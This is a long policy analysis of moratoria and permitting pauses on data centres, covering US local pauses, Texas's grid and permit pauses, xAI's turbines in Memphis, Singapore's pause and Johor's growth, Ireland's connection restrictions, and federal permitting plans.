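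WilmerHale reports that at a hearing on 28 July 2026 the judge pressed Imperial County to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified its pause. The question suggests the judge had doubts, but it was not a ruling. A decision against the county could weaken other emergency pauses in California, but it would have little effect in states such as Georgia, where a local government doesn't have to show an immediate threat.

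In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer sued on 15 June over a city moratorium on large electrical connections, arguing that the state's utility commission, not the city, regulates electricity demand. Four days later, Thor Equities sued the city of Urbana, Ohio, in federal court. On 20 November, The Legal 500 still described case law on these moratoria as scarce. For now, developers and local governments have to rely mainly on older cases about other kinds of building.

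### Changing the zoning where a pause is unlawful

Virginia's counties generally cannot impose a moratorium, so Loudoun and Prince William changed their permanent zoning rules to end most by-right approvals. A 1975 ruling went against Fairfax County's freeze on site plans. Greene County then tried an interim ordinance that put the whole county into a single zoning district, but the Virginia Supreme Court struck that down too, in 1977, as arbitrary and unreasonable. A permanent zoning amendment is safer because the state expressly gives counties the power to make one.

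Amending the rules also takes longer. Loudoun took more than a year to complete its amendment, Bommarito says, whereas most local governments adopt a moratorium within a single cycle of meetings. While an amendment is pending, developers can file applications under the old rules. Prince William's final steps were quicker. Its planning commission had recommended the change by 18 September 2026, according to Urbano's *Data Centers* (2026), a weekly trade briefing. The supervisors voted days later, though with a grace period until December.

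Once in force, the amendment can affect more projects than a pause because it has no end date. Suppose a county receives ten applications a year. A one-year moratorium would delay ten projects by up to 12 months each. A special exception requirement that adds six months, the middle of Acres' estimate for Loudoun, would delay 50 projects over five years by six months each, and the board could refuse any of them.

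Pennsylvania's municipalities face a similar bar on moratoria. Bommarito says they have to rely on indirect methods, such as refusing permits where public facilities are inadequate. That approach works only if the municipality can show a real shortage in each case.

### Permanent bans

A few local governments have banned data centres altogether. In August the National League of Cities listed three: Monterey Park in California, Marshall County in Indiana and St. Charles in Missouri. On 14 September the governing body of Woodford County, its fiscal court, unanimously passed Kentucky's first permanent ban. The measure also restricts landfills and large battery storage.

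Two of these bans followed temporary pauses. Monterey Park began with a 45-day pause under the California emergency law now at issue in Imperial County. Marshall County began with a two-year moratorium in February 2025 that also covered solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. But pauses more often lead to regulation than to bans. Social Circle, Georgia, extended its 90-day pause once, then replaced it with a requirement for special use permits.

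According to the Legal 500, a permanent ban would "almost certainly be doomed to failure", because a local government may not completely exclude a lawful use of land. That is too broad a claim for the whole country, since the rules on exclusion differ between states. A landowner's claim for compensation would be difficult. The Supreme Court treats a permanent rule as an automatic taking only if it removes all economically beneficial use of the land, and an owner who cannot build a data centre can usually still farm the land or build something else. A state-law claim that the ban is exclusionary therefore looks like the greater threat to the ban.

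### How much local opposition has held up

Many pauses don't stop any project that is ready to build. Urbano lists nine local votes for pauses in one week of September 2026. No applications were pending in Alachua, Florida; Woodburn, Oregon; or Foley, Alabama. Lima, Ohio, exempted a Google data centre already under construction, and the pause in Statesville, North Carolina, doesn't affect one that Compass is building. But in McDonald, Ohio, the village council acted a day after a developer presented plans for eight to 12 buildings.

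Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, told Carolina Journal that he doubts local moratoria have much practical effect, because few places have the power lines, water and land that a data centre needs. In places that do, he expects a moratorium to delay the project or push it into a neighbouring jurisdiction. Sanders opposes moratoria, but Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, which calls for stronger public oversight, also concludes that moratoria will not slow projects already under way.

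Yet a pause can end a project that is still at an early stage. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer proposed a $1 billion campus, backed by Meta, on more than 1,000 acres. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew its rezoning request. Opposition can have the same result without a moratorium. In September the developer of a proposed data centre in Prosper, Texas, withdrew hours before the town council was due to discuss it.

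The best-known estimate of such losses is $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects. It comes from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI-security company 10a Labs. The estimate dates from early 2025, before most of the pauses existed, though people still quote it as if it were current. At least 130 of the 213 dated instruments in Bommarito's survey, or 61%, came later.

The $64 billion is the value of the projects, not the cost of the delays. Data Center Watch classed $18 billion of it as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. A $10 billion campus would add $10 billion to the total whether the developer started it six months late or abandoned it. The figure also covers all local opposition, including protests and lawsuits, so it doesn't measure the effect of moratoria. Data Center Watch's next edition reported $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects for the second quarter of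 2025 alone. Adding the two totals could double-count projects that remained on hold.

Project cancellations appear to have risen sharply since then. Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* reports six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 75 so far in 2026. Iceotope sells cooling equipment for data centres and doesn't explain how it counted, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much lower estimate, with 2.3 GW of capacity delayed, against 38 GW expected to come online in 2027. Both estimates could be roughly right, because Iceotope presents its count as a sign of community opposition in general, whereas Tom's Hardware counts only projects that local bans delayed.

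## Texas's pause on grid connections, and sites that make their own power

In August 2026 Texas stopped approving new connections between large data centres and its main power grid while officials audited the projects that had applied. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs that grid under the supervision of the state's Public Utility Commission. In early December the audit was still unfinished, and there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals.

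### How a large site joins the Texas grid

A developer applies to the utility that owns the power lines near its site. The utility does a study, then ERCOT studies the effect on the wider grid, and the developer signs a connection agreement. Before the site can draw power, ERCOT must approve it for "energisation", or switching on.

Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, added duties for sites of 75 MW or more. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a developer must:

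- pay at least $100,000 for the utility's first screening study
- show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site
- make a financial commitment towards the transmission lines it will need
- disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one
- disclose backup generators that could meet at least half of the site's demand.

Some duties continue after connection. In a grid emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its market options, it can require a site with that much backup to run its generators or cut its consumption. Most large users that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply during forced power cuts.

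The law left many of the financial terms to the Commission. The Commission's March 2026 draft proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026). Developers would also have posted refundable security of $50,000 per megawatt, but would have lost about 80% of it if they cut back or abandoned the project. The developer of a 500 MW site would have paid a $25 million fee and posted another $25 million as security. On 18 September the Commission adopted a softer version that dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

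ERCOT has also changed how it studies requests. In June 2026 the Commission approved "Batch Zero", in which ERCOT studies many large projects together and divides the available grid capacity among them. Studying each project alone can miss the combined effect of several data centres that rely on the same lines. Developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt in July to take part.

ERCOT sorts the projects into three groups. "Base load" has already had enough study, "studied load" needs the Batch Zero study, and the remaining projects must wait for a later round. Applications for that round should open in summer 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

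Even before the pause, ERCOT planned to start the Batch Zero study by 2 September 2026, publish results on 9 April 2027 and confirm each project's share of capacity by 8 June. Those shares would cover 2028 to 2032, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The pause was therefore unlikely to reduce the power available in 2026 to any project that needed the study.

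### What Abbott paused in August

In a letter of 3 August, Abbott (2026) told the Commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in ERCOT's connection process before letting any more proceed. Each project had to give details of its owners, tax breaks, power supply, water use and effects on neighbours, and the Commission and ERCOT had to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. Abbott said the audit was necessary partly because some data centres had not complied with an earlier state survey of their water and power use.

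ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to be energised. It also planned to ask projects between 25 and 75 MW, totalling about 8.8 GW, for information, but said it had no authority to stop them from connecting.

Governor Abbott's letter applied only to ERCOT's connection process, so a data centre could still go ahead if it generated all its own power or was outside ERCOT's territory. About 50 counties are outside that territory, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The letter names no exemptions, and these gaps came from the limits of ERCOT's authority. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) therefore overstated the order's effect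 when it announced that the audit had to finish before "any data center project moves forward".

Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concludes that the directive was not a moratorium on development. Developers could still build, but a large site that depended on the grid could not switch on. Few sites seem to have been close to switching on. ERCOT expected to include six large users in its August stability assessment, which comes before a site is switched on, and thought up to 17 might qualify for the November assessment.

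The research firm BNEF expected a larger effect. It estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt. BNEF made the estimate within days of the order, before anyone knew how long the audit would take.

The delay to Batch Zero may be fairly short. If the study starts on 17 December, when the Commission is due to discuss the audit, it will start 106 days after ERCOT's original deadline. If it then takes as long as ERCOT first planned, the results will come in late July 2027 instead of April. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to move the April date, so it may be able to recover some of the time.

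### Why the queue overstates what developers will build

Abbott justified the audit by citing about 474 GW of connection requests, roughly 90% of them from data centres. The total is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 GW, set on 22 July 2026.

Requesting power does not commit a developer to build. Developers can request it at several possible sites and build at only one, which is why Senate Bill 6 makes them disclose similar requests. Some developers apply before they have a customer, financing or equipment. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

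Keeping a place in the queue is also cheap compared with building. At the Batch Zero rate, the developer of the $2 billion, 300 MW data centre planned in Tonawanda, New York, would have to post $15 million in security, less than 1% of the project's cost. That should deter applicants with no money, but a well-funded developer might still hold places for several possible sites.

ERCOT's sorting in September gives a better idea of which projects are serious:

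| Group | Projects | Demand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

These figures come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. They add up to 496.5 GW, more than the August total, so the two counts probably used different dates or definitions. The classifications were also conditional on the audit.

ERCOT excluded about 61% of the demand it sorted. Some of those projects may return in the next round, so exclusion doesn't prove that a project was speculative. The remaining demand was still 194 GW, more than twice the record peak, so Texas has a capacity problem even after this filter. But 66 GW is a better guide to near-term plans than 474 GW, though some of that 66 GW may never be built.

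POWER Magazine reports that representatives of data-centre companies at a Texas Senate hearing in July generally supported tougher entry requirements and rules to make large users pay their costs, but disagreed about whether Batch Zero's checks would work.

### The second pause, and what has ended

On 21 September Abbott closed much of the gap for self-powered sites. He ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects until ERCOT completed its review. On-site gas turbines need air permits, so developers could no longer avoid the pause by staying off the grid. The order also covered separate companies building power plants for data centres, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026).

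| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What it stopped | Batch Zero and the energisation of data centres of 75 MW or more | State environmental permits for data-centre projects |
| Sites with only their own power | Not covered | Covered if they needed a permit |
| Sites outside ERCOT's territory | Not covered | Covered if they needed a permit |
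| Status in early December | No public sign that it had ended | Ended by 16 November |

The permit pause did not stop all permitting at first. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. These included preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026). Abbott's press secretary replied that "no permits have been approved".

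TCEQ said it had suspended the construction permits that the groups found. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. This suggests that where software grants routine approvals, a sudden pause requires more than telling staff to stop signing them.

The permit pause lasted eight weeks. On 13 November the governor's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first appears to have been an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre at Starbase, in the far south of the state. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but according to other accounts, ERCOT had finished only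 the information-gathering.

ERCOT told the Commission on 5 November that 93% of 465 projects had responded. That leaves about 33, and Abbott's letter says any project that fails to comply must be denied a connection. Two ERCOT reports are due on 10 December, one verifying which projects can stay in Batch Zero and the other covering community impacts. If the Commission lets connections resume at its meeting on 17 December, the grid pause will have lasted about four and a half months.

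A broader pause could follow. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027. During her campaign, she promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators pass stricter rules. Its effect would depend on whether she used only ERCOT's authority over connections or also stopped permits, as Abbott eventually did.

### Generating power on site

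Grid delays give developers a reason to generate their own power even without a pause. Kern argues that the Texas projects under construction tend to have both their own power supply and a customer. His column gives examples rather than a count, but the pattern is plausible because a developer with a paying customer loses more by waiting.

An "islanded" site has no grid connection and generally stays outside ERCOT's process. It avoids the wait for the grid, but it needs its own backup in case a generator fails. Batch Zero includes a route for sites that combine on-site generation with a smaller grid connection, and another for sites that agree to let ERCOT cut their supply when local lines are overloaded.

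A developer can also build beside an existing power plant, but this may take power from other customers. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires a review of many such arrangements. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect once it has the information it needs, and the Commission then has 60 days to decide. If the Commission misses its deadline, the arrangement is approved automatically. The review takes at most 180 days, so a developer can plan around it more easily than around a pause with no fixed end.

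### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known case of a developer using gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid power is in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a disused factory there into a data centre called Colossus. The company says it built the first phase in 122 days. The grid could not supply all the power xAI wanted that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

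The turbines started running without an air permit. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs and estimated their combined capacity at about 420 MW. The county health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, treated them as temporary equipment that could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. Opponents argued that the exemption did not cover what was effectively a power plant. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July, about a year after the first ones arrived.

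xAI took the same approach in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where it installed turbines to power a second data-centre site. Mississippi regulators also treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary, and xAI ran them before it had a permit. The NAACP threatened to sue over this site too. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 turbines.

By then the federal Environmental Protection Agency had rejected the main legal argument for running the turbines without permits. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, it said that putting a turbine on a trailer does not make it a "non-road engine", an exempt category meant for mobile machinery. The rule did not penalise xAI for what it had already done, and by early spring no court had decided whether the company had broken the law.

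On-site generation helped xAI build quickly, but so did running the turbines before it had a permit. A developer that waits for its air permit would save less time. It would also depend on a different agency, and Abbott's September order showed that a governor can stop that agency's permits too. Generating power on site puts more of the pollution near the data centre, which can give neighbours a new reason to oppose it.

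The Memphis city council considered a one-year moratorium on data-centre development in autumn 2026 but chose a shorter pause, according to BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). Colossus had been running for about two years by then.

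## What earlier pauses did in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped most new data centres in 2019, and Ireland tightened its rules on grid connections in 2021. Both have since replaced those restrictions with longer-term rules, so their effects can be studied in a way that the American pauses of 2026 are too recent to allow. Each is a natural experiment, because outcomes before and after the policy change can be compared. But there is no closely similar country that carried on without restrictions, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the change the restrictions caused.

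### Singapore's pause and the small allocations that followed

Approved data-centre capacity in Singapore was rising fast before the pause. In the five years to early 2021, the government approved 14 data centres on industrial State land, with a combined IT capacity (the power available to the servers) of 768 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In the previous five years it had approved 12, with 307 MW.

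Singapore's government stopped releasing State land for data centres and stopped companies from developing new ones on State land they already held. Because the state owns most of Singapore's land, this came close to a general halt. The government told the industry about the pause in 2019 and used it to study how data centres could grow sustainably, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024). Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that developers still finished some existing projects and expansions during the pause.

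The review ended around January 2022. By then Singapore had more than 70 data centres with about 1,000 MW of capacity, and the government intended to be "more selective" about new ones (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). On 20 July 2022 the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) opened a competition for new capacity (IMDA, *Launch of pilot Data Centre*, 2022). They received more than 20 proposals and a year later awarded about 80 MW to four bidders: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*, 2023).

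The pause officially lasted three years, but developers waited about four years for the first award of capacity and longer for a working data centre. According to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*, DayOne, which is using capacity from the 2023 competition, planned to open the first phase of a 20 MW data centre in 2026. That is about seven years after the pause began.

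In a May 2024 roadmap, the government promised at least 300 MW of additional capacity "in the next few years", plus 200 MW reserved for operators that use green energy (EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*). A second competition opened in December 2025. On 21 August 2026 the agencies provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial area, and draw at least half their power from green sources. The agencies will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months (EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026)).

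Singapore lifted its pause in 2022, but its two competitions awarded only 280 MW in the seven years after 2019. That is 40 MW a year, roughly a quarter of the earlier rate of about 154 MW a year (768 MW over five years).

### Growth across the border in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has almost caught up with Singapore in data-centre capacity in about six years. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, reports that Johor's capacity grew from almost zero in 2020 to 396.9 MW in 2024. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 94 MW in 2023 and 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026 (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). Knight Frank, another consultancy, also puts Johor at 1,110 MW and Singapore at 1,118 MW (EdgeProp, *Johor leads Asia Pacific data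 centre pipeline*).

The forecasts are much less reliable than the counts of working data centres. Cushman & Wakefield puts Johor's future capacity at 3,088 MW, while Knight Frank puts it at 8,542 MW. As with the Texas queue, much of the capacity in the higher figure may never be built.

Some companies have used data centres in both Singapore and Johor, across the border in Malaysia. In 2021 Singapore's trade ministry named Alibaba and SEA, a Southeast Asian internet company, among the firms with data centres in Singapore. SEA and ByteDance now use data centres in Johor, according to DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), and Alibaba has opened a cloud region there. Singtel, Singapore's former state telephone company, is developing a campus of up to 200 MW in Johor with Telekom Malaysia. DC Byte, which sells market data, says Johor is taking regional growth that used to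 be concentrated in Singapore. AMRO says Singapore's ban "helped boost" investment in Johor, but lists it as one cause among several.

Singapore's agencies seem to have accepted this division of work. When they announced the 2023 winners, they praised proposals to link data centres in Singapore with others abroad.

More than 90% of Johor's present capacity opened after the 2023 count, but Singapore's pause ended in 2022, so the pause alone does not easily explain Johor's growth. Construction time accounts for part of the delay. Singapore also still released very little capacity after the pause, under terms that AMRO considers less economical for the largest cloud companies, and this may account for another part. But the AI boom also began in those years and raised demand for data centres almost everywhere.

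By a rough calculation, projects displaced from Singapore could account for 72% of Johor's capacity in mid-2026. If Singapore had kept approving 154 MW a year for seven years, it would have approved about 1,075 MW, which is 795 MW more than the 280 MW it awarded. The 72% figure assumes that this entire shortfall moved to Johor and opened by mid-2026. The true share could be much lower, since some projects probably went elsewhere or were never built. It could also be higher, because Singapore's approvals had more than doubled from one five-year period to the next and might have kept growing.

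### What else drew data centres to Johor

AMRO finds that Malaysia has the lowest average electricity price of the five Southeast Asian economies it compares, along with comfortable reserves of generating capacity and little water stress. The government also offers generous tax allowances. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that land costs are also low.

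Most of these advantages apply to all of Malaysia, so the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, is a useful comparison. It has hosted data centres since the 1990s but had only 107 MW in 2024, about a quarter of Johor's total. Johor's obvious advantage is being next to Singapore. But Singapore's undersea cables and skilled technicians would have attracted some developers to Johor even without the pause, so the comparison doesn't prove that the pause pushed data centres there.

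A special economic zone shared by Johor and Singapore offers a corporate tax rate of 5% for 15 years. It can't explain Johor's early growth, since the two governments signed the zone agreement in January 2025, when Johor already had nearly 400 MW of data-centre capacity.

Access to chips may matter more. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced chips directly since 2022, the year Singapore's pause ended. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), Chinese companies responded by leasing computing power in Southeast Asian data centres where the chips were legal. In November 2026 Washington moved to close this route, and on 24 November it blacklisted seven related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If Johor's growth now falls sharply while Singapore's limits stay the same, that would suggest that Chinese demand for chips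 accounted for much of the boom. Some of the investment also comes from American companies, including Microsoft, which had bought three plots in Johor by early 2025.

Johor has also attracted projects so large that Singapore might never have accommodated them. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one AI campus there has 473 MW of IT power, more than Singapore awarded in both competitions combined. Counting all 473 MW as displaced would be hard to justify, because nobody knows whether a developer would have built such a campus in Singapore without the pause.

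The combined data-centre capacity of Singapore and Johor matters more for the growth of computing power than how it is split between them. That capacity rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to 2,228 MW in 2026. Singapore's pause may have slowed the growth, but it didn't prevent capacity from more than doubling.

### Johor starts to refuse projects

In April 2024 Johor set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies to check each proposed data centre's power and water demand. Applicants must pass this check before they can seek planning permission, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. The state rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck* reports that the rejection rate was also up to 30% in 2025, and that grid connection delays now determine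 which projects stay on schedule. In late 2025 Johor also banned the two most water-intensive types of data centre.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament in February 2026 that the country had stopped approving new data centres unrelated to AI, but would still approve those that offered AI-related benefits (Malay Mail's *Malaysia freezes new non-AI data centres over power and water concerns* (2026)). Such a restriction could speed up AI by leaving more electricity and water for AI data centres.

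Developers can go elsewhere if building in Johor becomes harder. Thailand had 859 MW under construction in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,039 MW in all of Malaysia. Cushman & Wakefield says Thailand and Indonesia are absorbing demand that established hubs cannot meet. But a second round of displacement would take time and would depend on how quickly those countries can supply power.

### Ireland's stop on new connections

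Ireland restricted electricity connections rather than land. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed the operators of the high-voltage grid (EirGrid) and the local networks (ESB Networks) to assess data-centre applications more strictly. The two companies had to consider whether a site was in an area short of grid capacity, whether it could provide its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its demand when the system was under strain.

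The CRU said a moratorium was not appropriate and would go against government policy, but the criteria were so demanding that they amounted to one in practice, according to Mondaq's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The effect was clearest around Dublin, where the industry is concentrated. EirGrid effectively stopped offering new data-centre connections there and indicated that this would last until about 2028.

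Data centres nevertheless used more electricity every year. These are the official figures from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office, with the yearly increase worked out from them:

| Year | Data-centre use (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 242 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 280 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 420 | 8% |
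| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

Data centres in Ireland drew an average of about 458 MW in 2021 and 875 MW in 2025, an increase of 91%. All other electricity use rose by about 3% over the same period, so data centres accounted for more than four-fifths of the country's extra demand. Irish meter records do not label data centres, so the Central Statistics Office identifies them through operators' names, industry reports and checks on very large customers. It may miss some, but that is unlikely to explain a near doubling.

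### Why Irish use kept rising

The direction limited new connections but did not cancel existing ones. A connection contract sets the most power a data centre may draw, and a new site usually starts well below that limit because the operator opens one hall at a time and fills it with servers as customers arrive. Developers that already had contracts in 2021 could keep building, and operating data centres could draw more of the power they had reserved.

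Malaysia's figures show how large this reserve can be. Its data centres were using 1,102 MW in April 2026, only 54% of the 2,050 MW approved for them, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026). In December 2024 they had used 434.5 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). That is an increase of about 42 MW a month. If Malaysia had stopped every new approval in April 2026, its data centres could have continued growing at that pace for almost two years before they reached the approved limit:

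(2,050 − 1,102) ÷ 42 ≈ 23 months.

The calculation suggests that a one-year pause on approvals may not visibly affect electricity use until after the pause ends. It is only an illustration, because some operators will never use all the power they reserve.

The Irish figures are consistent with a delayed effect. The annual increase peaked at 1,261 GWh in 2022, the first full year of the restrictions, and was about half that in 2024. Developers using up their old contracts would produce roughly this pattern. Changes in demand or more efficient equipment could also explain the fall, and the CSO figures don't show how much each contributed. Even the smaller increases of 2024 and 2025 were larger than any before 2021.

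### Connection in return for new generation

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a permanent policy. It mostly followed a draft published in February 2025, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). Large data centres can again apply for grid connections, but only if they add to the country's power supply. The main rules apply to connections above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or about 10 MW.

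A large data centre in Ireland must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the most power it may import from the grid, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*. The plant must be dispatchable (able to produce power when asked) and sell into the wholesale market. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the new capacity therefore also serves homes and other businesses. The developer must also arrange new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's annual demand, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

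A 100 MW data centre running at full load all year would need about 100 MW of dispatchable plant. It would use 876 GWh a year, of which about 700 GWh would have to come from new renewables. A wind farm averaging 30% of its maximum output would need a capacity of about 270 MW to supply that. Building the plant and the wind farm could take longer than building the data centre, so getting a data centre running under the policy may take longer than it appears.

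If a connected site's promised generation performs poorly, the network companies can reduce the power it may import or make its supply interruptible, according to William Fry, an Irish law firm. An application could still fail because the site is in a congested area such as Dublin. O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe the policy as replacing a "moratorium style approach" with a structured one. The official annual figures end in 2025, so they don't yet show whether many developers will accept the terms.

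### How the two pauses compare

| | Singapore | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities restricted | New data centres on State land | New grid connections, above all around Dublin |
| How long | 2019 to 2022, with the first new award in July 2023 | November 2021 to December 2025 |
| What replaced it | Competitions that awarded 80 MW and 200 MW | Connections for sites that bring new generation |
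| What happened at home | Capacity rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to 1,118 MW in 2026 | Electricity use rose 91% from 2021 to 2025 |
| Where projects went | Many probably went to Johor | No official count |

Singapore held down domestic data-centre growth far more than Ireland did. The difference probably comes from both how strict each restriction was and how much approved capacity was still unused when it began. Singapore also kept a fixed limit on new capacity after its pause, whereas Ireland now lets developers connect as much as they can match with new electricity generation.

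Ireland offers much weaker evidence on displacement. The CSO measures electricity used in the country, so its figures don't capture projects that developers took elsewhere, and no single neighbouring region grew as Johor did. Developers could have spread Irish projects across Europe, where they would be hard to trace.

Johor's success also depended partly on being close enough to Singapore to serve the same customers quickly. Proximity matters less for training AI models, which does not require fast responses to users. Developers can therefore consider training sites much further away, as long as they have power, chips and a government willing to approve the project.

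## Two federal plans for American data centres: faster permits and a national halt

A developer can avoid a county or state pause by building elsewhere in the country, but it could avoid a national halt only by building abroad. President Donald Trump's order of July 2025, which is in force, aims to speed up federal permits for data centres. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction nationwide, but neither chamber of Congress had passed it by late November 2026.

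### What the permitting order changes

The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI work. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

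Any data centre that fits the definition passes the second test, so the other tests matter mainly for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories.

The order changes how federal agencies apply the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires them to study the effects of major decisions such as granting a permit. Categorical exclusions let agencies skip the full study for types of action that normally have no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centres, and directed them to work on new ones. It also presumes that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review.

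Other provisions are meant to shorten the remaining reviews. A federal permitting council may publish a timetable for each project and move it into FAST-41, a programme that coordinates reviews of large projects. Agencies must also do a single assessment of how common construction work affects endangered species, covering the next ten years, instead of assessing each project separately.

A data centre usually needs no NEPA review if it is on private land and needs no federal permit or money, so these changes save it little time. Changes to air-permit rules could help more projects. The order told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its Clean Air Act rules, and in May 2026 the agency proposed revising them to allow earlier construction.

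### Data centres on federal land

The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land, and allows the military to lease land on its bases. A US Geological Survey study identified an area of Interior Department land nearly the size of Montana that might be suitable for data centres, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*.

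In June 2026 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved its first AI data centre, near Boulder City, Nevada. BLM amended the developer's existing permission for a solar farm there to allow an 80-acre data centre. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that BLM held no public comment period and prepared no new environmental review. In September an Interior Department judge froze the approval, finding that BLM had probably acted arbitrarily in treating the two projects as substantially the same. According to the opinion article *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*, BLM then asked to reconsider the approval, which lost effect in October.

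So no data centre had a valid approval on BLM land at the end of October, but many developers had applied. BLM records list at least 17 proposed campuses and 13 related projects, such as power lines, on more than 24,000 acres in six western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*.

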